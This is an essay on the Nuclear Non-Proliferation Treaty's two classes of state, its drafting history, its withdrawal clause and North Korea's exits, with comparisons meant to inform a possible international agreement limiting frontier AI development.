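# The two-tier Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: how states without nuclear weapons kept leverage, and whether the same means would work for frontier AI

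## The treaty's two classes of state and what each was promised

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the main international agreement on who may have nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took force on 5 March 1970, and nearly every state has since joined. Its members fall into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China may keep nuclear weapons. The other members have promised not to acquire any, and in exchange they received promises of help with civil nuclear energy and of negotiations on disarmament.

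A two-tier agreement allows an upper tier of states to hold a restricted technology and forbids it to a lower tier. A deal that let only a few states build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would be such an agreement. The excluded states would have to work out what they could do if the terms turned out badly for them or the upper tier stopped keeping its side. States without nuclear weapons have been working on that problem for more than half a century.

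### Where the line runs

The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (the initials stand for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs), separates the two classes by a date. Under Article IX(3), a nuclear-weapon state is one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so the upper tier was full from the first day. A member that builds a bomb later breaks the treaty and does not move up a class, and a state that tests one outside the treaty, as India did, still counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state for the treaty's purposes. (Even the names came out of bargaining. American drafts at first had "nuclear" and "non-nuclear" states, and officials added the word "weapon" to placate India, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's account of its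 own work, ACDA (2025).)

The five nuclear-weapon states gave up little under Article I. Each promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Goldschmidt, chairman of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), described this in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* as the unwritten law of the nuclear club and saw no real concession in it. The five stayed free to help one another build weapons. Goldschmidt added that they could also transfer weapons among themselves, but Article I bars transfers to "any recipient whatsoever".

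Article II contains the main obligation on non-nuclear-weapon states. Each promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". The last phrase covers devices for excavation and other civil engineering, which several governments wanted. American negotiators argued from 1966 that nobody could tell a peaceful device from a bomb. In compensation, Article V promised these states cheap access to any benefits of peaceful explosions. Goldschmidt called Article V a dead letter, because the United States ended its civil tests in 1973 and the idea faded.

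### Inspection, technology, disarmament

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Safeguards are IAEA inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Goldschmidt thought this one of the hardest clauses for the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept, because states had previously accepted limits only in return for assistance. In 1966, according to ACDA, Canada objected to the "discriminatory" features of the American proposal and wanted safeguards for every party, while Britain would not open its own civil plants. A year later President Lyndon Johnson and Prime Minister Harold Wilson offered to let inspectors into their countries' peaceful facilities voluntarily. Goldschmidt compared the offer to a traveller choosing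 which suitcases the customs officers open. The Soviet Union refused to make a similar offer.

The industrial states, at least, accepted these terms in return for Article IV, which affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination" and commits them to exchange equipment and know-how. West Germany, Japan and Italy feared that the nuclear powers would outcompete them commercially, and Goldschmidt reports that their one condition for renouncing weapons was complete freedom in the civil field. He summed up the result as a rule that forbids nuclear explosions and allows everything else, including plants that can produce the explosive material. West Germany evidently read it the same way, since on the day the treaty took force it signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium. A member can therefore acquire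 much of what a bomb requires while complying with the treaty, which specialists call latent capability.

The disarmament promise in Article VI grew weaker as the treaty was drafted. A declassified State Department history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, records the changes. In September 1967 Mexico proposed that each nuclear-weapon state should negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a ban on all tests, an end to weapons manufacture, and the liquidation of stockpiles. The American delegation did not want any specific measures in the text, and the Soviet delegation agreed. The United States then rewrote the opening so that the duty fell on "each of the Parties", nuclear or not, and asked for "verifiable" agreements. The Soviets objected to "verifiable", and it was dropped. Romania wanted a review if the nuclear powers had not taken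 specific measures within five years, but did not get one.

The treaty kept only a duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Goldschmidt concluded that the nuclear powers had stripped the commitment of its binding nature. That is a little strong, since a duty to negotiate is still a duty, but a government can claim to be meeting it more or less indefinitely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, notes that the treaty has no provisions for verifying disarmament. Inspectors can catch a lower-tier state cheating, but nobody has the job of determining whether an upper-tier state is meeting its duty.

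The states without nuclear weapons also cannot vote themselves better terms. Under Article VIII(2), an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then sitting on the IAEA's board. Moving the 1967 date, or writing a deadline into Article VI, would therefore need the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states. Britain proposed the board members' veto to reassure West Germany, a state without nuclear weapons, which worried that a majority might force amendments on it. In November 1967, American delegates conceded to the Soviets that the procedure was so difficult that only a very widely acceptable amendment could pass.

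### How the lower tier got its clauses on time, review and exit

The negotiations ran from 1965 to 1968, mainly in Geneva, in an Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, describes the final text as largely the product of talks between those two. This is clearly true of Articles I and II. The two powers spent 1966 arguing over a proposed NATO nuclear force in which West Germany would have shared. Washington gave up the force, and after that neither side would let anyone reopen the two articles. On 24 August 1967 they presented identical drafts, with the safeguards article still blank. Under these drafts, the treaty would last forever, with one review conference after five years and a right to withdraw on three months' notice.

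Italy objected to the first of those terms, unlimited duration. Its ambassador told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a permanent promise by the states without weapons would imply a political disparity with the nuclear powers, and asked for a renewable 15-year term. In October Italy formally proposed a fixed term, after which the treaty would renew automatically for every party that had not given notice. West Germany, Japan and Switzerland also opposed unlimited duration. Rusk guessed that Moscow would accept no less than 25 years, and Soviet delegates privately said the same.

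The American delegation outlined two options for leaving the treaty after 25 years. Under the first, a conference would decide by majority vote whether parties could denounce it. Under the second, each party could denounce it on its own. The delegation warned Washington that the Germans and Italians would not see the majority version as a real right of termination, because no government could use it alone, and in December it offered the Soviets the individual right. But under Article X(2) of the treaty that governments signed seven months later, a majority of the parties would decide after 25 years whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for a fixed period or periods. Italy had asked for an individual right to leave and instead got one vote at a conference, held in 1995, that turned out to matter a good deal.

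The states without nuclear weapons did better on reviews. Japan, West Germany and Romania all wanted a conference every five years, and West Germany wanted it to have "teeth and claws". The Soviet Union resisted, arguing that regular reviews contradicted the idea of a permanent treaty. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, answered that reviews could remove incentives for withdrawal. Article VIII(3) provides for one conference after five years and lets a majority of the parties call further ones at five-year intervals. The reviews also cover the purposes of the preamble, which contains the stronger language on disarmament. Britain had asked for the preamble to be included, and the Soviet Union had opposed it. The parties may review the treaty's operation, but the article gives them no power to act on what they find.

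The exit clause changed least. Goldschmidt likens it to the one in the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Brazil and Romania wanted to drop the duty to explain a withdrawal to the UN Security Council. Nigeria wanted to let a state withdraw if other states' failure to join upset a regional balance of power. The co-chairmen accepted neither change. *Nuclear Policy 101* (2021), a set of lecture notes, presents easy withdrawal as deliberate, saying that midway through the talks negotiators wanted to hold the superpowers' growing arsenals "hostage" to the threat that smaller states would arm. The American record supports this only in part, since the superpowers' own draft already contained the exit clause and they refused to widen it. The combination of the exit clause and Article IV did cause concern at the time. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes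 a State Department analyst's warning, as the treaty neared UN approval in 1968, that a state could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly acquire a weapon.

How much a state gained seems to have depended a good deal on whether the superpowers needed its signature. The Soviet co-chairman called West German adherence essential, and the American delegation expected Moscow's decision on the treaty's duration to depend partly on whether West Germany would otherwise stay out. By contrast, the Americans considered proposals from Burma, Brazil, India and Sweden "obviously unacceptable". Mexico was an exception. It was unlikely to build a bomb, yet its drafts became the basis of Articles IV, V and VI, apparently because many other delegations wanted similar provisions and because Mexico was willing to accept weaker wording and then canvass for the result.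 Its ambassador, García Robles (1968), told his government in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* that the superpowers had also taken up some Latin American changes at the General Assembly. Argentina and Brazil still withheld support over peaceful nuclear explosions.

### "Nuclear apartheid" and the reply

States complained that the treaty was discriminatory while it was still being drafted. The best-known version of the complaint came thirty years later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), in which an adviser to India's prime minister defended the five nuclear tests India had just carried out. Singh asked why nuclear weapons would make India dangerous if they made the five recognized nuclear powers more secure, and why deterrence wouldn't work in South Asia if it worked in the West. He pointed out that many states without nuclear weapons were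 protected by an ally's, so the burden of abstaining fell mostly on countries like India that had no such ally. He put great weight on the members' decision in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, which he said made the unequal arrangement irreversible. Until then, he argued, India could have lived with leaving its nuclear option unused.

Singh was justifying a decision his government had already made, and some South Asians did not believe him. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal denied that India's bomb had anything to do with fighting apartheid, and noted that testing contradicted New Delhi's long-held doctrine that nuclear deterrence is "abhorrent". This is a fair criticism of India's motives, but it does not refute the argument about the treaty.

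The reply to that argument is that unequal rights served everyone's security, including that of the lower tier. The United States told other governments in August 1967 that the spread of nuclear weapons would "diminish the security of all nations". A state that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours give it up too. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet delegates in Geneva, later estimated in *What Next for the NPT?* (2005) that there might have been 30 or 40 nuclear-weapon states without the treaty. Nobody can check that figure, and he had helped to write the treaty. In response to the 1998 tests, the Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* added that the more states have the weapons, the harder it gets to keep them from terrorists and criminals.

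These are good reasons for Article II's ban on new bombs. They are much weaker reasons for the date in Article IX(3), because a world of five nuclear powers being safer than a world of forty does not show that it is safer than a world with none, or that the five should always be the same states. Singh's critics were mostly defending the ban, while his best point was about the permanence of the existing arsenals. A lower-tier state can consistently accept the ban and object to that permanence, and most have. For them the practical question is whether they can still contest the arrangement, by changing it or making it harder to maintain.

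### What a remedy needs

With amendment closed, states have had five other remedies. A state can leave under Article X(1). It can stay and threaten to leave, which is more persuasive if it has a latent ability to build nuclear weapons. It could bargain over renewal when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. It can object at review conferences to how the nuclear-weapon states are keeping their promises. Or it can decline to join, which requires no treaty clause.

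For any of these to work, the lower tier must have something to withhold, such as a signature, a vote or continued abstinence, and a chance to withhold it. The upper tier must also care whether it does. Italy and West Germany met all three conditions in 1967. They had not yet signed, the draft was still open, and both superpowers wanted West Germany in particular to be bound by the treaty.

The states without nuclear weapons held their own conference in Geneva in August 1968. They had wanted to hold it earlier, while they could still press for changes to the text, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain delayed it until after the treaty opened for signature. Goldschmidt recalls a month of bitterness and resentment. The delegates passed resolutions on disarmament, technical assistance and safeguards. The nuclear powers sent observers, who made no statements.

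## Leaving the treaty: Article X and North Korea

A state without nuclear weapons can leave the treaty on its own by giving three months' notice, whereas amending the text requires a majority of members and the consent of the nuclear-weapon states. North Korea is the only member that has tried to leave. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect, and announced in January 2003 that it had left. The other members have never settled whether it is still a party to the treaty.

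In UNODA's text, Article X(1) lets a party leave once it "decides" that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its country's supreme interests in danger. The state must give three months' notice to every other party and to the UN Security Council, and must include a statement of the events it "regards" as having jeopardized those interests. A country could not properly leave over a trade dispute, for example, since that has nothing to do with nuclear proliferation, but the article names no one to check whether a state's reasons qualify.

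### Who judges the reasons

George Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, thought that he and his colleagues had meant the Security Council to check withdrawals. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) argue this from the drafting history in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, and Bunn wrote more about that history with Roland Timerbaev, who had been on the Soviet side.

*The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) traces the wording to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The British and Americans brought a draft to Moscow that listed grounds for leaving, such as a breach by another party or a nuclear explosion by a country outside the treaty. It also let a state that wanted to leave call a conference to assess the situation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could shed obligations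 that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he wanted nothing in the text that hinted at China, which was close to its first test. The phrase about extraordinary events was the compromise. When the Americans and Soviets later copied it into the NPT, they added the requirements to notify the Security Council and state the reasons for leaving.

Brazil objected to the additions in February 1968, arguing that the UN Charter gave the Council no part in "the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". An American delegate answered that a withdrawal could affect international peace, so the Council ought to discuss it. The Soviet delegate said the Council would do its job better if it heard the reasons from the departing state. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the three-month notice period exists to let the Council gather information and negotiate a response. They argue that if the Council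 finds a threat to peace, it can delay or forbid the withdrawal, impose sanctions, or make the state give up nuclear equipment it acquired as a member.

Daniel Joyner, in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues instead that the departing state alone judges whether its reasons are sufficient. A party may leave if "it decides" that the events have occurred, and it must report the events that it "regards" as serious enough. The only limit Joyner accepts is the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, which rules out leaving on a pretext. He also argues that procedural defects don't void a withdrawal, relying on the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada, who compared the notice to the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States usually neglect that duty, and nobody thinks this makes their self-defence unlawful.

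American practice also supports Joyner. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, under a clause with nearly the same wording, President George W. Bush cited a changed world and future missile threats but no specific extraordinary event. No government, including Russia's, disputed that he was entitled to leave. In 2007 the United States conceded in a working paper that the NPT "conveys no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect", even if other states find the reasons frivolous. Bunn and Timerbaev reply that the ABM Treaty sets no precedent because it had only two parties and no role for the Security Council. Their reply is fair on what the Council may do about an exit, but it does not address the words "if it decides", which are the same in both treaties.

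Both camps cite the same history of the negotiations, by the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker. Bunn and Rhinelander quote his view that a withdrawal would directly concern the Council, which might find a threat to the peace and apply sanctions. Joyner quotes him as saying that the existence of extraordinary events "is left completely to the decision of the withdrawing party". These statements are compatible, because a state can be the sole judge of its own reasons while the Council judges whether its departure, whatever the reasons, endangers others. The Council's power to act comes from the UN Charter and would exist even if Article X had never mentioned the Council. Joyner seems to be right that nobody can reject a withdrawal notice because its reasons are poor, and Bunn and Rhinelander are right that a departing state may face binding orders anyway.

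Those orders would have to come from the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states holds a veto. These five states therefore police withdrawals by states without nuclear weapons, but any one of them can block action against a state that wants to leave.

### The notice of 1993

North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985. According to its state news agency (KCNA, 2003), it joined because it wanted nuclear power, Western suppliers would not sell it reactors, and the Soviet Union made membership a condition of help. Moscow then agreed to supply three reactors, but the project got no further than a land survey. North Korea relied instead on its own reactors, a simple type that runs on natural uranium and uses graphite, both of which it could produce at home. This type is also a convenient source of plutonium for bombs.

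The treaty gave North Korea eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force, but it took more than six years. North Korea said it could not sign while American nuclear weapons were in South Korea. The United States withdrew them in 1991, and in January 1992 it and South Korea called off that year's Team Spirit, their large joint military exercise. North Korea signed later that month. KCNA presents this as the United States giving way to North Korea's demands, which overstates North Korea's influence, since President George H. W. Bush was pulling back short-range nuclear weapons around the world at the time. Still, North Korea lost nothing by delaying and got the conditions it had asked for.

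The IAEA carried out six inspections between May 1992 and February 1993. The inspectors concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and they asked to see two more sites. North Korea said these were military bases. In February 1993 the agency's board backed the inspectors, and the Team Spirit exercise resumed. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, citing the exercise and accusing the inspectors of bias.

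Bunn and Timerbaev find these reasons weak. They write that such exercises had taken place many times before and did not involve nuclear weapons, and that a complaint about inspectors hardly amounts to an extraordinary event. The three governments that keep the treaty's official documents (the United States, Britain and Russia) also publicly "questioned" whether the reasons met the standard, though Kennedy Graham pointed out in the New Zealand Herald that nothing in the treaty gives them the right to do so.

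The UN Security Council (1993) responded to the notice "with concern" in resolution 825, adopted on 11 May, which called on North Korea to reconsider and to let the inspectors back in. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. China had insisted that the text contain no threat of sanctions. North Korea ignored the resolution. Bunn and Rhinelander believe that China would not rule out vetoing a stronger American proposal because it wanted to push the United States into direct talks.

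The talks led to a joint statement on 11 June 1993, in which the United States gave assurances against the threat or use of force, including nuclear weapons, and promised to respect North Korea's sovereignty. With one day of the three-month notice period left, North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

North Korea then claimed a "unique status", neither fully inside the treaty nor fully outside it. It let inspectors change the tapes and batteries in their monitoring equipment but refused full inspections. KCNA quotes an American official and the head of the IAEA as having accepted this status, though it had a strong motive to interpret their words that way. Whether or not they had accepted it, North Korea was now giving inspectors less access than other members did.

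The largest gain came a year later, though accounts of the exit often confuse the two episodes. Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994, when North Korea's withdrawal notice had already been suspended for a year. Bunn and Timerbaev place his call from Pyongyang in 1993 and credit it with the suspension. They write that Defense Secretary William Perry was arguing for force to President Bill Clinton when Carter telephoned to say that North Korea would negotiate, but Perry only became secretary in 1994. North Korea triggered the 1994 crisis by starting to unload spent fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. It also quit the IAEA on 13 June 1994.

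The result was the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite reactors and related facilities and to remain a party to the NPT. The United States agreed to organize a consortium to build two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was ready, the United States would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the lost energy. It would also give formal assurances against nuclear attack, and both sides would lower barriers to trade within three months. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until the consortium had delivered a significant portion of the reactor project, so the inspections that had started the dispute were put off for years.

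### Collapse and departure

The American side was late with most of what it had promised. According to KCNA, the consortium signed the supply contract almost eight months after the deadline, broke ground in August 1997 and poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002. The oil came irregularly, and Washington announced a substantial easing of sanctions only in September 1999. These are North Korea's grievances, and the dates are easier to trust than the motives it alleges.

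KCNA leaves out the evidence that North Korea was meanwhile working in secret to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. American officials confronted North Korea with this evidence in October 2002. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, it apparently admitted the work and later denied it. If the evidence was sound, North Korea had accepted oil in return for freezing one weapons programme while it pursued another. In November the United States decided to stop the oil, and North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* records that North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December and that they left four days later.

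On 10 January 2003, four days after another critical IAEA resolution, North Korea announced "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal". The statement, in KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), cited the American "axis of evil" speech, the threat of pre-emptive nuclear attack and the end of the oil shipments. It denied any intention to make nuclear weapons, said that nuclear activities "at this stage" would serve only peaceful purposes, and offered to prove this to the United States through a separate arrangement if American hostility ended.

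North Korea had served all but one day of its three-month notice in 1993, so it claimed that it owed only one more day and that its withdrawal took effect on 11 January 2003. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, complain that this left the Security Council a single day to respond. If the 1993 notice was still running, North Korea was still relying on its 1993 reasons, and a military exercise ten years earlier was a poor justification for leaving now. If it was relying on new reasons, it needed to give a new three-month notice, which would have ended on 10 April 2003, the date that Asada and Joyner accept as the effective one. Bunn and Timerbaev concede that the argument about the single day lost most of its practical importance once the three months had passed.

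North Korea did notify the Security Council. The French ambassador, who was presiding that month, circulated the letter and promised consultations the following week (UN News, *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord*, 2003). The consultations produced no result. The Acronym Institute reports that China and Russia blocked even a Council statement before 10 April. On 8 April, du Preez and Potter (2003) noted in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* that the treaty was about to lose one of its 188 members for the first time.

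China, Russia, Japan and South Korea instead joined the United States in talks with North Korea. In a joint statement of September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and to return to the NPT at an early date. Having left the treaty, it could bargain over its return. But the promise did not last, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

Five days later the Council adopted resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace and allows binding measures. It imposed sanctions, demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, and ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) counts a second such resolution, 1874, after the second test in 2009. North Korea's safeguards agreement was to last only while it belonged to the NPT, so leaving the treaty had also ended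 the agreement. The Council's order to obey the treaty's central obligation and the safeguards agreement purported to undo both departures. In *Introductory Note to the UN Security Council Resolution 1874 on Non-Proliferation* (2009), Joyner doubts that the Council clearly has the authority to do this. Bunn and Rhinelander had said in 2003 that the Council could do roughly this, but it did so only after a nuclear explosion had changed China's and Russia's votes.

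The Council kept tightening sanctions until 2017, when North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test. By then the country also had missiles with intercontinental range. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and held enough fissile material for up to 40 more.

North Korea's status under the treaty is still in dispute. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, describes how officials at NPT conferences kept North Korea's nameplate behind the chair's desk. Setting it out would have implied that North Korea was still a member, and throwing it away that it had left. The treaty has 191 parties by the usual count, which includes North Korea, and 190 without it. Members have reasons to keep the matter vague. If North Korea left lawfully, a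 state can cheat, leave and then arm, and the arming would not break the treaty. If it never left, it has been in open breach for two decades and the other members have been unable to do anything about it.

### What the threat won and what departure cost

North Korea's 1993 notice was a successful use of Article X and brought little penalty, only one Security Council resolution without sanctions. Within three months the United States had entered direct talks, which ended with an American promise on nuclear weapons and left North Korea under lighter inspection than before. The 1994 Agreed Framework owed more to the spent fuel than to the notice, but North Korea could still have revived its suspended withdrawal at any time. Other states gained too, because the agreement restrained North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years, which is more than the Security Council had achieved.

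The notice worked partly because it gave the United States three months to prevent the departure by offering something, and the need for an offer grew more urgent each week. In 2003 North Korea allowed only one day, which left no time for an offer. It may not have wanted one by then. Bunn and Rhinelander suggest that Kim Jong Il had decided the negotiations were no longer producing enough to justify staying in the treaty.

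It is harder to say whether leaving the treaty helped North Korea get the bomb. Its plutonium came from a reactor it built before joining and ran while a member, and it expelled the inspectors before announcing its withdrawal. Leaving can add legal cover. Members of Iran's parliament have proposed withdrawal, and Joyner explains the attraction as being on the same legal footing as Israel, India and Pakistan, whose nuclear programmes break no treaty promise. North Korea had that status for less than four years before the Security Council reimposed the obligations by resolution.

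The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea for three and a half years after it left the treaty in January 2003. The first measures, in July 2006, followed missile tests and covered missile-related trade, and broader sanctions came after the nuclear test in October. A government could conclude that the Council does not punish withdrawal itself, at least when a permanent member objects, and that penalties begin with weapons tests. But North Korea is a poor guide to what other states would face if they left. It had little foreign trade to lose, China on its border, and enough artillery and other weapons aimed at Seoul to make an attack on it very dangerous. A country that buys reactor fuel abroad would be more vulnerable, because its safeguards agreement would lapse when it left, and Article III(2) forbids members to supply nuclear material without safeguards.

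### Proposals to make leaving harder

In 2004, at a preparatory meeting for the 2005 review conference, Germany proposed that members agree that a state could not withdraw while it was, or was "alleged to be", in breach of the treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander quote the proposal without comment, but the word "alleged" is a problem because any accuser could have blocked a withdrawal. Germany also wanted a state that withdrew to remain answerable for breaches it had committed as a member. France argued that such a state should lose the use of nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired as a member. Others suggested that a state prove its full compliance through inspections before it could withdraw.

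The European Union combined several of these ideas in a 2005 proposal. Everything a member had developed for peaceful purposes would stay under safeguards after withdrawal, and a state that left would have to freeze imported facilities and equipment so that inspectors could see them dismantled or returned. Japan wanted suppliers to write a right of return into their contracts. Russia favoured making states more accountable for a decision to leave, as long as the treaty was not revised. Sally Horn, a State Department adviser, set out the American position in *NPT Article X* (2005). In the passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reproduced, she accepted that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right" but said that the other parties also had a sovereign right to consider what it meant for their security, and should make clear that "consequences will flow".

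A duty to return supplied equipment would have taken little away from North Korea. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, the Soviet Union had trained North Korean engineers in the 1950s and supplied a research reactor in the 1960s, long before the country joined the treaty. North Korea mined its own uranium and built its own reactors and its own plant for separating plutonium. The European rule suited the case better because it covered home-built facilities, but somebody would still have had to enforce it against a government that had just expelled the inspectors.

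The 2005 conference ended without substantive agreement, and the proposals lapsed. South Korea and the United States tried again in 2008, calling for an end to nuclear cooperation with any state that left the treaty. The only formal result Ford can find is Security Council resolution 1887, of September 2009. In it the Council "encouraged" suppliers to secure the return of their items from a state that withdraws and "urged" governments to make permanent safeguards a condition of supply. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. That point added little to existing law, since under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties withdrawal does not cancel obligations a state has already incurred.

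The most complete proposal came in 2020 from Pierre Goldschmidt (not the Goldschmidt who chaired the IAEA's board), who ran the agency's safeguards department when North Korea left. He accepted that states cannot be denied the right to withdraw. He wanted the Council to settle the consequences before a case involved anyone's ally, by passing a binding resolution that declared any notice of withdrawal a threat to international peace. A milder version would apply only to states that the IAEA had already found in violation of their safeguards agreements. The Council has not taken up the proposal.

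Ford attributes the failure to different motives among the states that resisted. Iran has an obvious interest in an easy exit from the treaty, and he suspects that the leaders of Saudi Arabia and Turkey might want one too. He argues that Russia and China tolerate proliferation when it mostly troubles the United States and its friends. He spent years opposing both governments as an American official, and his account of them is correspondingly harsh, but it fits the record of 1993 and 2003 reasonably well.

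The largest group has no plan to leave the treaty. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the bloc of mostly developing states, see the treaty as unequal and believe the nuclear-weapon states have failed to disarm. In their view, making withdrawal harder would lock in the states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals and faced no comparable pressure. Ford thinks this misreads the treaty, and gives the usual reply that these states are safer because their neighbours also forgo nuclear weapons. He adds that supporters of tougher rules usually want to apply them only to proven violators, but that this has persuaded few members of the Movement.

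Ford's reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A government may value that protection and still want to keep the one remedy that needs nobody's permission. The limit to proven violators would also leave the judgment to the IAEA's board and then the Security Council. In practice the five nuclear-weapon states sit on the board every year, and they have vetoes in the Council. Non-Aligned governments had just watched an American-led coalition invade Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

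Ford concedes two points to the other side. He finds something anomalous in changing the terms of exit for states that ratified a treaty with an express right to leave. He also would not tell an American ally such as Poland, South Korea or Taiwan to sacrifice its existence to nonproliferation if its American guarantee had collapsed and it faced invasion by Russia or China. He believes such cases would be exceedingly rare and that no state has yet made a serious claim to be one. But North Korea also claimed that its existence was at stake, and the argument over Article X began with the problem of who would tell the two kinds of claim apart.

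### Notice periods in other treaties

None of these proposals would simply have lengthened the notice, although three months is short for an arms treaty. Recent writers do not always get the figure right. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the NPT's notice as six months, perhaps by confusion with the American–Soviet treaties beside it in the same survey. The treaties themselves provide as follows:

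| Treaty | Notice | Who must receive it | Reasons required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | All other parties | No |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | All other parties and the Security Council | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | All other parties and the Security Council | Yes |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
| START I (1991) | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
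| New START (2010) | 3 months | The other party | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | The UN Secretary-General, as depositary | Yes |

Finke, who suggests a four-month notice period for an agreement on AI, reports that four months falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. The NPT's three-month notice is therefore shorter than that of roughly seven in ten of those agreements. A few more months would probably not have helped the Security Council in 1993 or 2003, because its members could not agree. A longer notice period matters more to the two sides that are bargaining, since it gives the state threatening to leave more time to seek concessions and its neighbours more time to prepare in case the bargaining fails.

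Under the 2017 prohibition treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, a state that is at war when its twelve-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. This prevents withdrawal in the circumstances where Ford thought it might be justified.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the major naval powers, had a harsher withdrawal rule. A power had to give two years' notice, and its withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so Britain and the United States were also free to build from the end of 1936. Any power thinking of leaving had to consider that it would release its rivals too. When a state leaves the NPT, the other members remain bound unless they also withdraw. Japan and South Korea, which have the most to fear from North Korea's bomb, have both stayed in.

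## Threatening to leave: latent capability, alliances and Iran

Japan and South Korea have stayed in the treaty, but both have gained from other governments' worry that they might one day build a bomb. A state that could build one but hasn't can ask for something in return for continuing to abstain, without a vote or notice. This has mostly worked for allies of the United States. Iran is trying it now from a much weaker position.

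### What an unused exit is worth

The economist Albert Hirschman (1970) wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that people can respond to a worsening firm or organization by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and pressing for change, which he called voice. If leaving is very easy, the members who care most leave first instead of pressing for change. But managers listen more to members who could leave, so voice works best when exit is possible but somewhat difficult. Hirschman added that people can't fully leave some things. Parents who move a child to a private school still live in a society that bad public schools have shaped. The NPT is similar, because a state that leaves gives its neighbours a reason to arm and still has to live beside them.

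In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer studied the same choice among governments. He counted about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, so leaving is fairly ordinary. An exit clause acts as insurance, so governments join more readily and promise more. A dissatisfied member that might leave also has more influence in disputes over how the treaty should work. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) welcomed Helfer's conclusion that withdrawals can sometimes help the treaty system function.

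However, Schmidt used data on every treaty registered with the United Nations and found that after a state left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. A state that only threatens to leave avoids that loss, but if it threatens often and always stays, others will stop believing it.

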